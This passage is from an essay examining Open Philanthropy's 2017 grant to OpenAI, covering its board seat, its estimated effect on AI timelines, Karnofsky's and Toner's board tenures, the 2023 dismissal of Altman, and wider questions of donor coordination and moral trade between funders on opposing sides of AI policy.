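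Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers when it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind were the leading organisations of this kind. It didn't say whether Amodei and Christiano had advised it about their own employer.

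Open Philanthropy planned a brief review every year and a more thorough one after three years. It would assess whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's actions or Open Philanthropy's views, and whether OpenAI was still a leader in the field. Renewal would depend mainly on whether OpenAI was reducing the risk from AI, or was at least moving in that direction with Open Philanthropy's help. The findings would be the best evidence about the grant, but Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published them.

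### Eight times as much as MIRI

Open Philanthropy's safety grants from the same period were much smaller. In 2016 it recommended about $5.5 million to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. MIRI got $500,000 that year and $3.75 million in 2017. The 2017 grant came to $1.25 million a year, an eighth of what OpenAI was getting.

Open Philanthropy had kept its 2016 grant to MIRI small partly because it feared that a large one would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. It also doubted the value of MIRI's approach and found the research hard to judge. It changed its mind about the amount after an outstanding machine learning researcher praised MIRI's work on *logical induction*, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It remained sceptical of MIRI's research in general, but now thought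 there was a real chance that the research would be extremely valuable.

So Open Philanthropy knew that people read grants as endorsements. It did not publicly raise this concern about its grant to OpenAI, which was 60 times as large as its first grant to MIRI.

The $3.75 million was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget, which implies that MIRI spent about $2.5 million a year. At that rate, $30 million would have funded all of MIRI's work for 12 years. But Open Philanthropy was often reluctant to provide too large a share of any organisation's budget, and half was already a lot. OpenAI could take a far larger grant because it had other donors.

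None of these grants paid for slowing AI down. MIRI was doing mathematics in 2017 and only later campaigned for a halt. If the OpenAI grant worked against the others, it did so by making the safety researchers' task more urgent or by drawing people and attention away from them.

### What the critics objected to

Ben Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, made both complaints within weeks of the grant. His argument that OpenAI was fuelling a race needs three premises to count against Open Philanthropy:

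1. OpenAI's research could lead to superintelligence.
2. A close rival makes the leading developer hurry and take less care over safety.
3. The grant made OpenAI a closer rival.

Hoffman illustrated the second premise with DeepMind, which he saw as the clear leader before OpenAI. A comfortable lead would have let DeepMind stop to check its work whenever it was about to do something dangerous. With OpenAI close behind, each lab might rush out its own system, which it trusted more, for fear that the other would release a careless one first. OpenAI also planned to publish its results, which would help others join the race.

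Several commenters on the essay thought this described the field poorly, because Google Brain and Facebook's AI laboratory were already doing similar research, and Microsoft and Baidu probably were too. Another commenter thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had done far more to start a race, because its win humiliated a country where people care about Go and got governments across Asia interested in AI. If half a dozen strong laboratories were already competing, adding one more made less difference.

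Hoffman thought the first premise was probably false. In that case, he argued, OpenAI instead did harm by attracting money and talent that should have gone to groups like MIRI, which worked on the long-term problem. The new grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four such groups combined, and it would take up a good part of Karnofsky's time for AI safety. One commenter replied that people had often ignored MIRI, and would take the same worries more seriously from an organisation that also did excellent AI research.

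OpenAI has since become a leading frontier developer, so the first premise looks much stronger than it did to Hoffman. This also strengthens his race argument and weakens the complaint that OpenAI was a distraction from the real problem.

Two weeks later, Hoffman (2017) examined the price of the board seat in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. The $30 million grant was only 3% of the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders had announced, which some people thought made the seat a bargain. Hoffman concluded that OpenAI must have wanted something other than money, and that the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's approval. Anyone who later wanted to help with AI safety would see OpenAI on the list of AI safety grants and take it as a recommendation.

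One reader couldn't think of anybody who had become more confident in OpenAI because of the grant. Another doubted that OpenAI needed approval, since it had famous founders and was hiring everyone it wanted. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, has also disputed that OpenAI was selling something. In an online discussion some years later, he wrote that new companies normally give board seats to major early backers. As he remembered it, the invitation from OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman was friendly, and Altman would not have minded a refusal.

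A third reader pointed out that OpenAI might not have received all the money pledged to it, so $30 million might matter a great deal. Hoffman answered that this would only bring back his first objection. He argued that either the money made OpenAI substantially bigger, which was bad if OpenAI was dangerous, or it didn't, and Open Philanthropy had given its reputation in exchange.

Later critics, most of them writing after OpenAI had become a commercial giant, added that the outcome was predictable because organisations rarely turn down enormous profits and power. They argued that a funder should have expected OpenAI's promises to weaken as it had more to gain from breaking them. One of these critics wanted everyone responsible for the grant kept away from decisions about AI safety. Defenders replied that a bad result doesn't prove a bad decision, and that punishing people for every failed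 grant would discourage funders from making worthwhile but risky ones. They also noted that OpenAI was still purely a non-profit in 2017. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because a non-profit can also seek money and power, as long as it doesn't pay out profits to owners.

### A third of the budget

Some critics have used OpenAI's cloud computing bill to estimate how much the grant mattered. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, reportedly a quarter of its expenses. That implies total spending of $31.6 million, so the grant's $10 million a year was nearly a third of it.

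The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show that the critics' estimate was about right. OpenAI spent $28.7 million in 2017, so the grant was slightly more important than they thought.

| Year | OpenAI's spending | Contributions received | $10 million as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $11.2 million | $13.8 million | (before the grant) |
| 2017 | $28.7 million | $33.2 million | 35% |
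| 2018 | $51.5 million | $49.9 million | 19% |

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, and the non-profit's later filings don't show what the whole organisation spent. The non-profit received another $33.6 million in contributions that year, bringing its total from 2016 to 2019 to about $130.5 million. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was 23% of that total, compared with 3% of the $1 billion in pledges.

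This weakens Hoffman's argument about the price of the seat, which assumed that the money was trivial to OpenAI, but strengthens his argument about the race. Open Philanthropy gave almost as much as Elon Musk, the co-founder who supplied much of the early money. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports his 2026 testimony that he had given $38 million.

The money may also have arrived faster than planned. A note to the 2018 accounts, in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, mentions a $20 million gift that a donor pledged in 2017 and paid in 2018. Open Philanthropy would have owed exactly that much after a first payment of $10 million. OpenAI didn't name the donor, so this may be a coincidence. If it isn't, OpenAI received the whole $30 million within two years, and it covered 37% of the $80.2 million OpenAI spent in that time.

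Microsoft alone invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the trial, more than 300 times the $30 million grant. Defenders of the grant often point to this difference, but it is weak evidence of how much the early money mattered, because Microsoft was investing in an organisation that earlier donors had kept running for years.

A better defence is that somebody else would have paid. Moskovitz thought OpenAI would almost certainly have got started without the grant. After going through old messages and talking to Karnofsky, he concluded that without it, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm before 2019, or its first donors might have given more. He was quite sceptical that the grant had sped AI up, and hoped it had slowed AI down.

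Some evidence suggests that other donors were available. When Musk left the board in early 2018, OpenAI announced a significantly larger contribution from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and several new donors, including Jaan Tallinn, who now funds the slowdown side. But OpenAI didn't say how much they gave, and they may have given the same amounts without the 2017 grant. OpenAI couldn't depend on the founders' pledges either, since total contributions by the end of 2019 were only 13% of the $1 billion pledged.

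OpenAI's plans also support Moskovitz's view. OpenAI later said that it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, more than it thought it could raise as a non-profit. It was therefore likely to look for investors whether or not Open Philanthropy gave it $10 million a year.

One critic compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract huge investment. With $100 million, OpenAI makes 100 draws, and its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The grant's $30 million raises this to about 73%, so it had about a 10% chance of making the difference. But if OpenAI could spend the full $1 billion, it was almost certain to succeed, and the extra $30 million made almost no difference.

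Moskovitz, who had served on the board of another AI laboratory, Vicarious, thought this was unrealistic. In his experience, a laboratory could raise more money without a spectacular result, as long as it had one enthusiastic investor and some smaller signs of progress. OpenAI would only have had to find another $30 million at some valuation, which is much easier than persuading Microsoft to invest a billion.

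### From 15 hours to five months

The table gives three rough estimates of how much sooner the grant made frontier AI arrive. Each estimate is the product of the four numbers above it.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of OpenAI's spending that $30 million covered | 7 | 9 | 12.6 |
| Share that nobody else would have supplied | 10% | 30% | 75% |
| Extra progress for each 1% of extra spending | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% |
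| Share of OpenAI's progress that moved the world's frontier | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| AI arrives sooner by | 15 hours | 10 days | 4.7 months |

Only the first row comes from the tax filings. The low figure is based on OpenAI's 2018 spending, the high figure on its 2017 spending, and the middle figure on the average of the two.

The second row covers the dispute between Moskovitz and his critics. It also covers money that would have come a few months later, because a short gap in funding matters less than a permanent loss.

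The third row accounts for diminishing returns. The low figure comes from Karnofsky's guess that ten times the money does about twice the good, which implies that 1% more money produces about 0.3% more progress. The high figure assumes no diminishing returns. The fourth row accounts for OpenAI being one laboratory among several. If OpenAI had made a discovery a month later, Google might have made it first.

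The high estimate is hard to believe, because new donors were joining within a year and OpenAI was already thinking about investors. The low estimate depends on nearly everything turning out in Moskovitz's favor. Ten days is little better than a guess, but a critic who thinks the grant brought AI forward by years would have to point to some effect other than the money.

Ten days is still about four times the delay that Lifland estimated for Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining. But the days aren't quite comparable if Amodei is right that extra time is worth more now.

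The grant could also have affected who joined OpenAI. One defender of the grant thought its cash mattered far less than the work of people who joined because they cared about AI risk. This person guessed that such people had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, mostly through ordinary work on more capable models. The grant can't have caused most of that, because Amodei and Christiano were already there. But if Open Philanthropy's approval accounted for 2% of a 12-month speed-up, its effect would be about a week, nearly as much as the middle estimate for the money. If it accounted for 5% of a three-year speed-up, the effect would be almost two months.

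So the argument that staff mattered more than cash can count against the grant. It helps the defenders only if those staff did enough good while they were at OpenAI. Christiano, for example, led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021, and according to the OpenAI Foundation he contributed foundational work on *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He did this work as safety research, but it also helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT.

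People disagree about how much faster AI development they would accept in exchange for better safety. A defender of the grant thought it would be an amazing trade if it made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, although he believed the real speed-up was much larger. A critic replied that he would be inclined to refuse the same 5% if the speed-up were 0.1%. Over Open Philanthropy's 20-year horizon, a speed-up of ten days is about 0.14%, which is more than either figure. Even 15 hours is 0.009%, which is still more than 0.001%. The 5% is harder to check, because hardly anybody outside the boardroom knows what Karnofsky achieved.

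### Karnofsky's four years on the board

Karnofsky appears as an unpaid director in OpenAI's filings from 2017 to 2021. He had one of eight board votes in 2018, so he had to rely on persuasion. Moskovitz described Karnofsky's role as making room for concerns about safety and governance, and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz added that it is hard to trace a board's decisions to any one director. There have been second-hand reports of good results that nobody can describe because of confidentiality, but an outsider can't give those reports much weight.

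The board had at least one chance to take a drastic step in this period. Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quotes a press report that the researchers who founded Anthropic asked the board to push Altman out. The report, based on three people familiar with the attempt, says that it failed and the researchers left OpenAI. Karnofsky was a director at the time, so it would be useful to know how he responded.

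Karnofsky then gave up his seat because of Anthropic, which his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* dates his resignation to autumn 2021 and says that he cited a potential conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had disclosed the relationship in 2017, but its only formal influence over OpenAI depended on someone who might have to leave the board if his future wife changed jobs.

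That September, OpenAI (2021) had appointed Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University who had worked at Open Philanthropy. Loeber infers that Karnofsky picked her to take over his seat. This is plausible, but OpenAI didn't present her as his replacement, and Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have had any formal right to choose one. If the grant bought only Karnofsky's four and a half years on the board, it cost about $6.7 million a year, or about $4.5 million a year if it also bought Toner's time, which ended in November 2023.

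In an interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2023, Karnofsky acknowledged the downside that Open Philanthropy had left out in 2017. He said faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also set some good precedents, and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He called OpenAI's overall effect highly debatable. He judged the grant separately, because much of its purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in early decisions.

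### The dismissal of Sam Altman

By November 2023 the board had only six members. Four of them dismissed Altman as chief executive: Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo. They said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

When she resigned, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company. She denied the common assumption that directors worried about AI risk had tried to slow the company down. The evidence since then mostly supports her. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that, in testimony for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance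 to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman rejected these descriptions on the witness stand.

McCauley's testimony is the most useful for judging what a board seat is worth. She was cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's structure when she joined in 2018. But that structure depended on the leaders keeping the board informed, and she came to doubt that the directors could trust what Altman told them. Toner has said that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, which left the directors no chance to raise concerns about it beforehand. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review.

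The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so we can't tell from the verdict whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

The grant changed the outcome of the vote to dismiss Altman only if it led to Toner's appointment and a director more loyal to Altman would otherwise have joined. Dismissal needed four votes on the six-member board, and Toner's was one of the four in favor. The dismissal would have failed if an ally of Altman had held her seat, but if the seat had been empty, the other three would still have been a majority of five.

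Altman was back within days. Staff threatened to leave, and Sutskever signed a letter calling for Altman's return. He testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Toner and McCauley then left the board. The directors could legally dismiss the chief executive, but no board seat, at any price, would have stopped employees from taking their skills elsewhere.

A defender of the grant pointed out that prediction markets had given Altman's removal a real chance of lasting, and that people would see the grant very differently if it had lasted. This is a good reason not to treat the failure as inevitable. But the attempt to remove him probably left safety advocates with less influence than before. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for very capable AI, told the court that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

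In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI promised its new alignment group, the Superalignment team, 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. One supporter of the grant took this as proof that the grant had worked. A sceptic replied that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2 times a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate for four years, it would be 311 times as large, and the promised amount would be less than 0.1% of it. OpenAI disbanded the team long before the four years were up. By the end of 2024 Campbell's team was being disbanded too, and she left because she saw nowhere else in the company to do the work she wanted to do.

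Christiano, the former housemate, has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and sits on its safety committee. He is a non-voting observer on the company's own board. The foundation appointed him for his expertise and announced no donation in connection with the appointment, so somebody worried about AI risk can evidently get a board seat without paying for it.

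### Hedge, cancelling grant or bet

Part of Open Philanthropy's reasoning in 2017 did resemble a hedge. Most of its other AI grants helped build a field of research, which takes decades to pay off. Suppose this work was worth 10 units if transformative AI was more than 20 years away and only 2 if it came sooner, while influence over a leading developer was worth 1 unit in the first case and 6 in the second. Adding the influence raises the total from 10 to 11 in the first case and from 2 to 8 in the second. This is how a useful hedge should work, and it doesn't require anyone to want AI to go faster.

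The grant was a flawed hedge, however. The money made the bad case slightly more likely, because it helped OpenAI move faster. The protection also ended too early, because Karnofsky and Toner had both left the board by the time AI was advancing quickly enough for the seat to matter most. If the influence was worth nothing from then on, Open Philanthropy was back to 2 units in the case it had tried to insure against.

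There is little reason to call the 2017 grant a cancelling grant, because Open Philanthropy wasn't paying anybody to slow AI down that year. Some of the grant's effects did work against each other, since it offered OpenAI both advice on safety and money that would make that advice necessary sooner. Any later grants from Open Philanthropy to slow AI down would also have to offset those ten days of speed-up, or whatever the true figure is, before they had a net slowing effect.

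The grant was mainly a single bet on influence. Open Philanthropy said so at the time, and the grant's size is hard to explain otherwise. The bet was reasonable to consider. OpenAI became extremely important, and sooner than most people expected, so Open Philanthropy was right about the hardest part. It was less careful about whether one director could get reliable information, whether it would keep the board seat after Karnofsky left, and what effect the unrestricted money would have.

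Open Philanthropy could have reduced the speed-up by giving OpenAI the safety research money it had originally asked for and requesting the board seat as well. Suppose OpenAI would have spent $3 million a year of its own on safety. A restricted grant of $10 million a year would then have freed only that $3 million for other work, and the middle estimate of the speed-up would fall from ten days to three. OpenAI would also have spent an extra $7 million a year on safety research, if it could have found enough people to do it. Altman might have refused to give up a seat on those terms, but if he was as relaxed about the deal as Moskovitz remembers, it would have been worth asking.

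## One funder's portfolio and a whole community's portfolio

Open Philanthropy recommended the 2017 grants to both OpenAI and MIRI, so its staff could compare the two. When opposing grants come from different donors, often nobody can make that comparison.

A single funder is being incoherent if it pays both to slow AI down and to speed it up, and wants nothing else from the grants. No single value for a day's delay can justify both.

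Two funders can back opposite sides and each still be coherent. Jaan Tallinn wants speed limits for AI, while the wider AI portfolio of Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, leans towards beneficial uses and faster progress in capabilities, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. If each funder follows their own best judgement, this is honest disagreement. It is also a failure to coordinate if both would have preferred some other use of the money.

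People who work on AI risk sometimes talk about the whole community's portfolio, meaning everything its donors fund. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe a loose set of communities with a tension between advancing AI through leading laboratories and making it safe. In an early example of this tension, MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's lead donor, who became DeepMind's first investor.

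Nobody directs a whole community's portfolio, so opposing grants in it don't show that anyone is being inconsistent. The donors may disagree, or they may not know what the others are funding. Finding out which is worthwhile, because a phone call can tell donors about each other's grants but probably won't settle a disagreement.

### Fixed budgets and changing opportunities

A funder can contradict itself even if none of its grants oppose each other. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) considers a funder that gives each cause a fixed amount every year. Its choices imply how much it values one cause compared with another, and those values can change from year to year for no good reason.

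Suppose the causes are human health and animal welfare, and all grants are the same size. In the first year, the weakest health grant the funder makes produces 10 units of health, while the best animal grant it turns down would have produced 2 units of welfare, so the funder values 10 units of health more than 2 of welfare. The weakest animal grant it makes produces 3 units of welfare, while the best health grant it turns down would have produced 5 units of health, so the funder values 3 units of welfare more than 5 of health. Together, these choices imply that the funder values a unit of health at between 0.2 and 0.6 units of welfare.

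In the second year, there are fewer good health projects and more good animal projects, but the budgets stay the same. Say the weakest health grant now produces 4 units of health, and the best animal grant that the funder turns down would have produced 5 units of welfare. Choosing the health grant over the animal grant implies that a unit of health is worth more than 1.25 units of welfare, at least twice as much as the year before.

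The funder could have done better for both causes. If it moves one grant's worth of money from animals to health in the first year, it loses 3 units of welfare and gains 5 of health. If it moves the same amount back in the second year, it loses 4 units of health and gains 5 of welfare. Overall, it gains 1 unit of health and 2 of welfare for the same money. Economists call this a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes things better by at least one standard and worse by none.

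The argument never compares a unit of health with a unit of welfare, so Coefficient Giving can't answer it by saying that its worldviews have no common scale. A better reply is that it would have to foresee in the first year what it will turn down in the second. Saving also solves part of the problem, because the animal budget gains its 2 units without any trade if it can carry money over. The health budget would have to borrow to gain anything.

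Sempere quotes a 2017 plan by Open Philanthropy to allow each worldview's budget to be saved for later. Open Philanthropy also liked the idea of giving up a modest amount of good by one worldview's standard to gain a huge amount by another's. Its actual policy was therefore less rigid than the one in the argument, and Sempere admits he had little insight into how the organization worked internally.

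He thinks worldviews could trade budgets, but that the exchange rate would depend on which side bargained harder. He would prefer that the funder estimate how much it values results in each cause. He concedes that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future, which includes most work on AI risk. But he thinks improving them would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions.

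### Slowdown advocates in the grant record

In November 2024 Michael Dickens, an individual donor who wants governments to slow or pause AI, wrote that Open Philanthropy didn't want to fund any organisation that worked against AI companies. He thought it preferred groups that looked respectable and played down the risk of extinction. A year later, in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (Dickens, 2025), he reported that his priorities had mostly stayed the same. If he is right about Open Philanthropy, it is unlikely to have funded both sides of the debate over how fast AI should advance, because it was avoiding one of them.

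Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy worked on AI governance and policy, had given a very different account a few days earlier in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024). He thinks frontier developers are creating enormous risks and taking inadequate precautions. Several of Open Philanthropy's grantees regularly criticised the companies in official communications, and he wished they did so more often. Some also proposed rules that almost every frontier developer seemed to oppose.

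Muehlhauser also wrote that grantees often advocated different policies, which were "sometimes ~opposite". So Open Philanthropy knew that some of its grantees were working against each other. He explained that its AI staff spent almost no time promoting particular policies and instead funded a large number of people to develop policies and argue about them. This makes sense while nobody knows which policy is best. But once two grantees are lobbying the same legislators in opposite directions, the funder is paying for both sides of a political fight as well as for debate about policy.

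The grants partly support each man's position. By the time Dickens wrote, Open Philanthropy had given about $9 million to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The group had also drafted the original version of SB 1047, a California safety bill that several large AI companies opposed. Funding the group is hard to reconcile with a refusal to fund anyone who works against the companies, although the $9 million may not have paid for any of the work on the bill.

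MIRI is a misleading example, because Open Philanthropy's early grants to MIRI came before MIRI turned to campaigning. One of them, listed in Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, paid for retraining people to work on AI safety. A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) later described MIRI as mostly a pause advocacy organisation.

Conjecture, a London company whose co-founder Connor Leahy has campaigned against building superintelligence, is a similar case. Longterm Wiki lists grants to Conjecture of $224,000 for a technical safety programme in 2023 and $223,000 for a cybersecurity bootcamp in 2025, neither of which was for campaigning. A grant to Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian group, did fund advocacy, but on global catastrophic risks, a wider subject than the pace of AI.

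That grant appears in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, alongside five others that total $6.4 million. The largest is $3.6 million for research on AI trends at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the rest went to groups that do research or train people. Six grants are a tiny sample, but they fit Muehlhauser's statement that most of the money went to training and basic knowledge rather than advocacy for specific measures.

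Dickens was therefore wrong if he meant every group that opposes AI companies, but he may well have been right about pause campaigns. There is no clear known example of Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving funding one, though this doesn't prove they never did. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counts 226 public AI safety grants from Coefficient in 2025, but its compiler didn't know how much Coefficient had given in unpublished grants.

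There is less evidence about funding for groups that oppose AI rules. Muehlhauser wrote that he and his colleagues were big fans of technological progress in general, with exceptions such as nuclear weapons and superhuman AI. Open Philanthropy funded work on innovation policy. It had also funded hundreds of people who rejected fundamental premises of its work on catastrophic risk, including some who doubted that AI poses such a risk. Some of them had probably argued against strict AI rules. But a grant for vaccine research or cheaper housing doesn't fund opposition to AI rules just because the recipient likes technology.

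### Whose portfolio is it?

Coefficient is also becoming harder to treat as one funder. In 2024 Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, regularly advised more than 20 donors besides Good Ventures on catastrophic risks. Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy work, so Open Philanthropy recommended those projects to other donors.

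Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, replied that this made less difference than it seemed. He estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and would probably continue to. Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for his own team. He said a shortage of promising right-of-centre projects was holding this work back, and millions of dollars were available for them.

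Habryka's estimate looks too high for 2025, at least before adjusting for what the other donors would have given anyway. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion that year. By Tuna's figure, about a fifth came from other donors.

Suppose Coefficient recommends a campaign for strict AI rules to one donor and a campaign against them to another. Each donor is acting coherently and may be happy with the advice. But Coefficient's staff would know that the two grants were about to cancel each other out, and if they never told the donors, they would be helping them waste money.

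### What a community can do better than one funder

The best argument for a community portfolio is that no donor can judge everything. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, had directed about $460,000 in 2025 when he wrote *My 2025 donations so far* (Ngo, 2025). He had stopped giving "on behalf of the AI safety community" and begun to back work he was unusually well placed to judge. He would now halve a $100,000 grant to a group that runs research hackathons, and wouldn't repeat one of about $25,000 for a public debate. He made both because he thought the community should fund such things. He is more confident about the researchers he talks to regularly.

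If another donor knows Congress as well as Ngo knows AI researchers, each will make better grants by specialising than by funding a bit of everything. The community's portfolio then draws on more knowledge than either donor has.

Having several funders also protects a good project from one funder's mistake. If three funders judge it independently and each has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that all three reject it is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

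This protection is weaker in practice because the funders aren't very independent. Campos and Schiff quote a criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and many of its donors and researchers have read the same essays and go to the same events. The money is also concentrated. Coefficient supplied more than 70% of the field's funding in 2025, according to rough totals in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Its share should fall to a little under 60% in 2026, mainly because other large donors are giving more.

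Having many funders also makes it more likely that one of them will fund a harmful project. If each of the three independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. The other funders lose nothing if the project is a useless charity, but a project that speeds up AI when AI should slow down affects everyone.

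A donor can't justify a grant to a frontier developer merely by saying that the community's portfolio has too little of that kind of work. If the donors who want a slowdown are right, nobody should fill that gap. The donor needs a reason to think that the others are pushing too hard or in the wrong direction, or that the developer will do something useful besides building AI faster.

### When other donors have already paid

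What other people give can change a donor's best choice, including whether to speed AI up or slow it down. Suppose one donor wants to delay AI by ten months, another wants to delay it by six, and moving AI by a month in either direction costs $1 million. If the first donor pays for all ten months, the second may spend $4 million on speeding AI up again. The two donors would then have spent $14 million on a six-month delay that the first could have achieved alone for $6 million. They would have wasted $8 million even though both wanted to slow AI down.

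For a donor who thinks that more delay is always better, other people's money affects how much difference a grant makes, but it is never a reason to fund the other side. In the contest model, for instance, another dollar does more for the side that has less money.

Donors also replace each other. Suppose a large funder plans to give a slowdown group the $1 million it needs, but a smaller donor gives it first. The large funder then spends its million on its next priority. The smaller donor's counterfactual effect is whatever that spending achieves, and if the next priority is a frontier developer, the smaller donor's gift has sped AI up.

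This is one reason donors like to wait for each other to give. Lightcone Commons, a new platform for coordinating grants, points out that investors want to be first because early shares are cheap, whereas donors want to be last. If somebody else pays for the projects everyone likes, a donor has more money left for the projects only that donor cares about.

### Paying both sides to stop

Donors who disagree may still agree on a better use of their money. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the example of two colleagues, Rebecca and Christopher. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity to fight a bill, and Christopher plans to give the same amount to a gun control charity to support it. A bystander points out that their gifts will offset each other. Both of them like Oxfam, so they agree to give it $2,000 instead. Each would rather give their own $1,000 to their chosen gun charity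 than to Oxfam, but prefers the deal to two gifts that cancel out.

The gifts don't have to be equal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he could redirect $1,000 and still give $9,000 to gun control. This assumes that one side's effect subtracts from the other's. If the result depends on each side's share of spending, as in the contest model, the two sides should cut their total spending by the same proportion.

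The donors may also disagree about whose charity is more effective. In one of Ord's examples, each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Rebecca then thinks the two gifts together do as much good as $500 given to her side alone. Since the deal sends $2,000 to Oxfam, she should accept it if she thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for gun rights.

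More generally, suppose a donor thinks their own side is k times as effective as the other, and that a dollar for the shared cause is worth v times a dollar for their own campaign. Without the deal, a pair of $1 gifts is worth 1 − 1/k to them. With it, they get 2v. They should accept if

v > (1 − 1/k)/2

When k is 2, this gives Ord's answer of a quarter. As k grows, the right-hand side approaches one half. So even somebody who thinks the opposing campaign is useless should take the deal if they value the shared cause more than half as much as their own.

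Suppose that one donor plans to give $1 million to slow AI down and another plans to give $1 million to speed it up. If they buy bed nets instead, their $2 million will avert about 490 deaths at the rate GiveWell estimated for its 2026 grant. But a donor who believes that AI may kill everyone might value a dollar for nets at only 1% of a dollar for the campaign. Under the formula, that donor should accept the swap only if they think their own side is less than about 2% more effective than the other. The two donors are more likely to agree on something closer to the dispute, such as defences against engineered diseases, which both might value highly.

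Repledge.com, a website set up before the 2012 US presidential election, tried to organise such deals between strangers. Users would name a party and an alternative charity, then hand over their money. If Democrats pledged $1 million and Republicans pledged $800,000, the site would send $1.6 million to the charities and the remaining $200,000 to the Democrats. The site's founder, Eric Zolt, asked the Federal Election Commission whether this was legal, but the commissioners split 3–3 and couldn't give clear advice. The site closed before anybody could make a trade.

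Ord saw no legal obstacle to a similar site for causes other than elections, such as gun control. He suggested that donors could also set an exchange rate, so that someone who thought their own charity was less efficient could cancel each of their dollars against 80 cents for the other side. Such a site would suit groups that argue about AI policy, but using one to cancel the election money that AI companies and investors spent in 2026 would probably raise the same legal questions as Repledge.

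Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle, because each side has to know that the other will keep its promise. Donors can check this fairly easily by asking for receipts, or both can place their money with a third party first.

It is much harder to know what the other donor would have done without the deal. Suppose a donor who wants to slow AI and a donor who says they would fund its development agree to redirect $1 million each to bed nets. There is an 80% chance that the second donor really would have funded AI development, and otherwise they would have bought nets anyway. If the first donor thinks both sides' AI spending is equally effective, they should accept only if a dollar for nets is worth at least a ninth of a dollar for slowing AI. If the chance is 50%, it has to be worth at least a third, and if the first donor is certain, any positive value is enough.

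Offering a deal can also encourage threats. Somebody might promise $10 million to an AI company only because they expect slowdown advocates to pay them to withdraw it. Ord's example is a person who starts eating meat hoping that others will pay him to stop. He doubts that this would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop offering deals if they thought the offers made things worse. That may limit the harm in the long run, but the first donors to offer such a deal might still lose a lot of money.

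A deal can fail even if both donors are honest. Kaufman, in *Counterfactual Trust*, notes that a gift to a charity brings it closer to the point where it can't use more money, which frees other donors to give elsewhere. This is a particular problem for compromise charities, because people with very different values support them. If two AI donors agree to fund nets, someone else who would have bought those nets may give the money to a frontier developer instead.

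### One donor and twelve advisers

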